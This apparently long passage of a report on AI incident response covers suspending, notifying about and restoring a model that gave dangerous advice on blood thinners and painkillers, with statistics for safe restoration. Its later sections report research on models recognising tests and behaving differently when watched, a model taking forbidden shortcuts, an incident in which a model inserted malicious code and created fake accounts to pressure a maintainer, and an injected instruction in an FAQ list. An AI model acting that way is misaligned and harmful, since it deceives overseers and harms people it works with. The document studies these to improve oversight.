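The left side is the harm avoided minus the harm that moves elsewhere, and the right side is the benefit lost by people who give up. The harm that moves elsewhere matters because users move, as some of Grok's probably did when X restricted only its public replies.

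Harm and benefit must be measured in the same unit to be compared. Let one point be the value of an average session in the provider's app, and let a serious bleed count as a million points of harm. If one in 200 dangerous answers leads to a serious bleed, the expected harm per dangerous answer, h, is 5,000 points.

| Surface | p | s | q | b | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
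| Provider's app | 1 in 20,000 | 20% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Pharmacy button | 1 in 500 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Hospital tool | 1 in 5,000 | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | −0.5 | 2.8 | No |
| API | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% | – | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | No |

For the pharmacy button, p·h is 10 points a session. If it were suspended, 60% of customers would go to the provider's app, where their questions about medicines would cause 3 points of harm. Suspension would therefore avoid 7 points of harm, well above the 1.2 points of benefit lost.

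Suspending the hospital tool would do harm even if nobody valued it. Three in ten nurses would instead use their phones to ask the provider's app, which is five times as likely to give a dangerous answer because it has no drug database.

The result for the provider's app depends on how small a part of it the provider can switch off. Sessions about medicines make up 5% of the total but produce all the dangerous answers, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose these sessions are worth 3 points each, and 40% of the users would take their questions to other products with the same model and failure rate. Switching off answers about medicines would then avoid 3 points of harm per session (5 minus the 2 that would move to other products) and lose 1.8 points of benefit, so the provider should switch off that function and leave the rest of the app running. In general, it should do the calculation for the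 smallest part it can reliably switch off.

The provider should also consider connected surfaces together. Once the app stops answering questions about medicines, pharmacy customers can't switch to it for those answers. If only 20% of them then find another product with the same fault, suspending the button gains 6.6 points a session instead of 5.8. The provider can reduce this switching further by blocking medicine questions sent through the API.

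A good fallback model makes the decision much easier. If everyone can use it and finds it equally useful, s is 100%, users lose no benefit, and the condition becomes p > q. The fault began with Monday's update, so the provider should test the previous version and, if it passes, roll back. A rollback can take a day, as it did for ChatGPT in April 2025, so it makes sense to suspend answers about medicines in the meantime.

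### Uncertainty, severe harm and vulnerable users

On Tuesday afternoon the provider doesn't know p. Suppose staff have read 1,500 pharmacy sessions and found three dangerous answers. That gives the estimate of 1 in 500 for p, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 170. At the low end, suspending the button would mean a net loss of about 2 points a session. At the high end, it would mean a net gain of about 25 points a session. When a mistaken suspension does so much less harm than a mistaken delay, the provider should suspend first and keep counting dangerous answers.

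The estimate of harm is just as uncertain. If one dangerous answer in 50 led to a serious bleed instead of one in 200, h would be 20,000 and the arguments for and against suspending the whole app would be evenly balanced. The API would reach that point only if every dangerous answer caused a serious bleed. The provider can therefore be much more confident about leaving the API on for coding than about leaving the app on.

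Averages per session also don't show the total harm. The app gives about 500 dangerous answers a day and the button about 200, so the app causes more bleeds even though it should stay on according to the formula. Many people would also reject the idea that enough small conveniences can outweigh a death. A provider can address this objection by setting a fixed limit, such as one expected serious injury a day, at which it must suspend the function responsible, whatever the benefits. Both the pharmacy button and the app's answers about medicines would reach that limit.

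Some users face much more risk than average. The known fault endangers only people who take blood thinners, many of them old. If they account for a tenth of the app's sessions about medicines, their risk is 1 in 100, rather than the average of 1 in 1,000. But some vulnerable people also lose the most from a suspension, such as someone with no doctor nearby who needs advice at three in the morning. The provider could replace the blocked answer with the number of a staffed medicines helpline, which would protect people on blood thinners and still give those without a doctor a way to get advice.

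### Suspend widely or contain narrowly

The main argument for a wide suspension is that the provider doesn't yet know what else is wrong. It found the blood-thinner error because a pharmacist happened to report it. The same update may have introduced errors into answers about insulin or epilepsy drugs, which nobody has checked. If the provider blocks only the words "blood thinner", it will also miss customers who give a brand name or don't mention the drug until later in the conversation.

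Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, applies information security practices to AI. He says organisations should often take a harmful system out of use while they look for the cause, but should match the response to the severity. After a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the company might suspend self-driving across its fleet or limit where the cars can go. A discriminatory sentencing tool could be withdrawn because judges could manage without it. Twitter's image-cropping tool, which cropped pictures of women in a biased way, could stay in use during the repair. He also wants organisations to plan for what users will do if a system is withdrawn.

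In its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute puts more weight on keeping services running. It warns of "excessive system-wide suspension" when an organisation can stop its AI system but can't see what is wrong with it. It also recognises the opposite danger, that staff will underestimate how far a fault has spread. It advises isolating the smallest possible unit, such as one data source or one tool, or switching to another model, while everything unaffected keeps working.

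In one of the institute's invented scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and the company's call-centre AI starts telling every customer that returns are free. If the company is unprepared, it is flooded with returns, can't find the cause and stops using AI for a time. A prepared company detects the altered text, switches to a backup list and keeps answering calls. The scenario is a good argument for keeping backups, but the prepared company's quick recovery depends on monitoring that finds the cause almost at once. The institute hopes that another AI system will eventually diagnose incidents and choose the narrowest measure that will contain them. A provider would have to test that system as carefully as the model it supervises, since a wrong diagnosis could leave the dangerous part running.

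The disagreement is mostly about how much the provider knows in the first few hours. Narrow containment works well only when staff can identify the faulty part. But fear of an unknown fault doesn't justify switching off everything. Suppose the provider has already blocked medicine questions and is considering suspending the rest of the app, whose sessions are worth about 0.9 points each. If the update had made those other answers as dangerous as the medical ones, they would cause 5 points of harm a session. The suspension would be worthwhile only if the chance of this were above 0.9 ÷ 5, or 18%, and nothing found so far suggests a fault that wide.

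On Tuesday afternoon, the provider should therefore block all questions about medicines, not just blood thinners, in its app, the pharmacy button and the API. It should leave the hospital tool on, with a warning to check any answer about blood thinners against the drug database, and keep the coding and customer-service products running. Staff should review these decisions every four hours, because restrictions that are sensible at 3 p.m. may be too wide or too narrow by evening.

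### Three notices

The provider needs to publish an immediate message before it knows the cause. It could appear in both apps and on the provider's status page:

> Do not rely on our assistant's advice about painkillers. Since 9 a.m. on Monday, it has told some people who take blood thinners that ibuprofen is safe for them. Taking both can cause serious bleeding. We have switched off answers about medicines. Please ask a pharmacist or doctor instead. The rest of the app is working. We will post an update by 6 p.m. today.

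The message gives the danger, the dates, what to do, what the provider has switched off and when to expect more news. It contains no speculation about the cause and no claim that the problem is rare. Software developers need the same facts by email, along with an error code that their programs can recognise, so that a blocked request goes to a fallback automatically.

The provider should then write directly to people who may have received a dangerous answer:

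> Between 9 a.m. on Monday 4 May and 3:20 p.m. on Tuesday 5 May, you asked our assistant about a medicine. Some of its answers were dangerous. It told people who take blood thinners, such as warfarin or apixaban, that they could also take ibuprofen or naproxen. If you take a blood thinner and have taken one of these painkillers, call a pharmacist or doctor today. Do not stop taking your blood thinner unless they tell you to. Call an ambulance if you vomit blood, pass black stools, or have a sudden severe headache or bleeding that will not stop. If you passed on our assistant's advice, please warn that person. You can reread your conversation through the link below, or call us free at any hour.

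This notice must help readers work out whether the fault affects them without frightening them into stopping a drug they need. The subject line should not mention medicines, because someone else may see it on the reader's phone.

Choosing whom to notify means trading reach against privacy. In those 30 hours, the app and the button handled about 750,000 sessions about medicines and gave roughly 875 dangerous answers. The provider could search the conversations for names of blood thinners and write only to those users, but it would miss anyone who never named the drug. A safer plan would be to notify everyone who asked about a medicine and telephone those whose conversations clearly contain the dangerous advice. An automated search would reveal less to staff than reading the conversations, but it would still process people's health information.

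The pharmacy chain should send the notice to its own customers, because they may never have heard of the provider. The provider should send the hospital a list of the affected answers and ask it to confirm that staff have checked the patients concerned. If the hospital doesn't reply, the provider should telephone.

The later report is for regulators, other providers and anyone deciding whether to trust the product again. Its summary might read:

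> On 4 May we released an update that gave dangerous advice about blood thinners in an estimated 875 conversations. We took 30 hours to learn of the fault and 20 minutes to switch off answers about medicines. We know of three people who needed hospital treatment. We tried to contact everyone who had asked about a medicine, and 91% received our message. Our release tests did not include questions about this combination of drugs. We do not yet know why the update changed these answers, and will report again by 30 June.

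The full report should explain how the provider estimated the number of answers, what it changed, how it tested the repair, who checked the results and what would lead to another suspension. If the provider hasn't found the cause, it should say so.

An organisation investigating an incident can publish some facts before the investigation is over. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in stages after an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the institute first published what had happened and its immediate steps, then its security improvements, and in October its analysis of the model's behaviour. People affected by an incident can act on the first of these reports months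 before anyone fully understands the cause.

### How many clean sessions are enough

Before restoring answers about medicines, the provider wants to show that fewer than 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous. It runs n test sessions and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

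(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. The provider therefore needs about 30,000 clean sessions to bring this bound down to 1 in 10,000. A hundred clean sessions would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100. If one of the 30,000 sessions produces a dangerous answer, the bound rises to about 1 in 6,300, and the provider would need about 47,000 sessions in total, with no further failures, to reach its target.

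At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy button would still give ten dangerous answers a day, and by the earlier assumption one person would have a serious bleed every 20 days. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the provider would need 300,000 clean sessions.

The provider can reduce the amount of testing by concentrating on the known fault. Suppose 2% of pharmacy sessions involve both a blood thinner and a painkiller, and the faulty version gave a dangerous answer in a tenth of them, which produces the overall rate of 1 in 500. To bring the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, the repaired model must fail in fewer than 1 in 200 of these sessions. Checking this takes only about 600 tests, provided none of them fails. But these tests don't cover insulin or epilepsy drugs, so the provider should run the targeted tests first and the broad ones afterwards.

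The 3/n rule also depends on the sessions being independent. Lonkar (2026) warns in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that several test cases from one user's session can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the provider rewords 300 questions a hundred times each to make 30,000 tests, the evidence may be little stronger than 300 tests would give, with a bound nearer 1 in 100. Taking one question from each of 30,000 customers would give much stronger evidence.

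Testing repeated repairs also weakens the evidence. Suppose the provider tests five attempted repairs, each of which still fails an average of once in 10,000 sessions. Each has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 23%. The provider also can't reuse test questions after engineers have used the failures to improve the model, because the new version may have learned the answers.

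Lonkar proposes using fresh tests for each version and dividing a fixed allowance for error among all the attempts, with less for each later one. In this example, his division would require about 35,000 clean sessions for the first attempt, 49,000 for the second and 57,000 for the third. This gives the provider a reason to repair the model properly before testing it, instead of submitting version after version until one passes.

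Pharmacists can't easily read 30,000 conversations to find dangerous answers, so the provider will probably use another AI model to check most of them. When UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, it treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. If the model catches 80% of dangerous answers, the provider needs 37,500 apparently clean sessions instead of 30,000. The provider can estimate the model's accuracy by having pharmacists check a random sample and a set of answers known to be dangerous.

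Lonkar simulated a marker that scores harmful updates too highly. With a large bias and 20,000 tests per update, a procedure that relied on the marker accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series. A procedure that first checked the marker against a more reliable standard accepted no harmful updates. The simulation used made-up data rather than a real AI system, but it shows that a large test can give a precise but wrong result when the marker is biased.

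### Why a model may behave differently in tests

Even a perfect marker can judge only the sessions it is given, and test sessions differ from real use. A tester might write, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen?", while a real customer might misspell the drug, mention it twenty messages earlier or ask on behalf of a parent. For a factual error like this one, these ordinary differences are probably the greatest threat to the test's reliability.

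The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

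A provider can't rely on the model to reveal that it has noticed it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Reassuringly, all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference,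 but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other.

An experiment with a newer model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which covers only one task, very tentative. The finding may also be compatible with the OpenAI result, because the added line told the model roughly what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

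Anthropic's audits suggest that the effect is not confined to one task. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's investigators found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Outsiders need that information to correct the test results for the effect.

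The error could be large enough to affect the decision to restore. If a model behaved dangerously five times as often in real use as in tests, roughly the ratio peralice found, 30,000 clean tests would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 2,000 on the rate in real use. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for medical advice, but the provider shouldn't assume that the model is as safe in real use as in tests.

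It can reduce the problem by testing with real questions, with names removed, and by comparing test results with results from real use as the service returns. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, because each method has gaps.

A failure in a test should count even if the model seems to have thought the situation was artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British incident and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. If the repaired model gives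 a dangerous dose, the provider should record a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the patient as fictional.

### Returning in stages

Because tests can mislead in these ways, the provider should treat the first weeks of real use as part of the evidence. Software companies often give an update to a small share of users first, which they call a canary release. Lonkar advises deciding before the release begins how large it will be, what conditions will stop it and who has the authority to stop it. The model must also stay unchanged throughout, or the provider will be monitoring a different version from the one it tested.

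For the pharmacy button and the app, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the answers | Sessions | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trial | Reviewers only; the model answers saved questions from 30,000 customers | 30,000 | Any dangerous answer |
| Supervised return | 1% of pharmacy customers, after a pharmacist approves each answer | 10,000 over ten days | Any dangerous answer, even if the pharmacist catches it |
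| Limited return | 10% of pharmacy customers | 30,000 over three days | Pause at the first dangerous answer; suspend at the second |
| Wide return | All pharmacy customers and 10% of app users who ask about medicines | A checked sample of 30,000 over a week | Pause at the first; suspend at the second |
| Full return | Everyone | A checked sample of 30,000 a month for three months | Pause at the first; suspend at the second in any month |

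The early stages limit the damage if the repair has failed completely. A model that was still dangerous in 1 session in 500 would give about two dangerous answers a day during the supervised return, and a pharmacist would probably catch both. If the provider fully restored the button at once, the model would give about 200 a day. If each answer takes two minutes to check, the supervised stage would need about five pharmacists. The provider could afford that for ten days, but could not afford to have pharmacists check answers across the whole service.

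The later stopping rules balance false alarms against missed faults. Over 30,000 sessions, a repaired model that fails once in 100,000 sessions has a 26% chance of at least one failure but only a 4% chance of two or more. A model that fails once in 10,000 sessions has an 80% chance of two or more. Suspending at the second failure would therefore usually catch the worse model and seldom reject the better one. The first failure still justifies a pause, because a pharmacist may see at once that the old fault has returned.

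Staff can check these limits as often as they like because the rule counts failures over a fixed number of sessions. But they should not recalculate a confidence interval every morning and end the stage at the first favourable result. Lonkar warns against this because such a result will eventually appear by chance.

Staff should also practise reversing a stage before the release begins. Reversal is harder with an agent that orders prescriptions, because a rollback doesn't cancel the orders it has already placed. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions beforehand and restricting them more tightly. Until the final stage, the agent could prepare orders for a pharmacist to send.

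### Who decides, and how to rehearse

The on-call safety officer, acting alone, should be able to switch off a function or surface, as in the framework by O'Brien, Ee and Williams. Restoring it should take several people. A severity scale like the one Anthropic drafted for bypasses could help if each level required a particular response. The officer would then have to suspend at the highest level but could use judgement at lower ones. A senior group should review the decision within four hours, and the function should stay off until they decide, even if they are late.

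The officer also needs protection from punishment for a reasonable false alarm. Otherwise the officer will not use the authority to suspend, because the lost revenue will be easier to see the next day than the injuries avoided.

Deciding to restore service is less urgent than deciding to suspend it, but involves a stronger conflict of interest. A safety manager, a clinician and an outside reviewer should make the decision, and all three must agree. The product team should present the evidence but have no vote. The Japanese institute wants senior executives to lead the preparations for incidents, which is sensible because only they can commit the money and staff. That doesn't mean the executive responsible for sales should decide when the evidence is good enough to restore service.

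Outside reviewers need to examine how the provider produced the evidence as well as the final numbers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which outsiders interview the people involved, check their work against good practice and use a table of each person's responsibilities. They tried it on two systems and interviewed six experts, with encouraging results, but have not yet shown that it prevents harm. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial, announced in November 2026, in which its staff will work inside OpenAI to judge how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. A reviewer of the medical repair could similarly check, for instance, whether the 30,000 saved questions resemble what customers ask.

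Outside review can delay the return of a service that people need. The provider should therefore choose the reviewer and agree on access before any incident, and reserve outside review for faults that could seriously injure someone. An internal team that didn't build the fix could approve the return of a model whose only fault was bad formatting.

Rehearsals show whether these powers work in practice. The provider should hold at least one at night without warning the on-call officer. It should record how long the officer takes to decide, how long each surface takes to shut down and whether the fallback can handle the extra traffic. The Japanese institute recommends a separate control system that keeps working when the AI system fails. A rehearsal should test this by making the normal controls unavailable, and should check that the switch doesn't depend on an assistant running on the faulty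 model.

Staff can test the notices at the same time by sending a clearly marked practice message to every deployer's emergency contact. If only 60 of 100 reply within an hour, the provider has 40 contacts to call or replace. Some exercises should begin with a false alarm, so that officers learn to decide how much to suspend, if anything, instead of suspending everything at every warning.

The people who approve restoration need practice too. An organiser could give them a report of 30,000 clean sessions that were all rewordings of the same 300 questions, on the day the sales team most wants the product back. If they approve restoration on that evidence, they need better training or more independence before a real incident.
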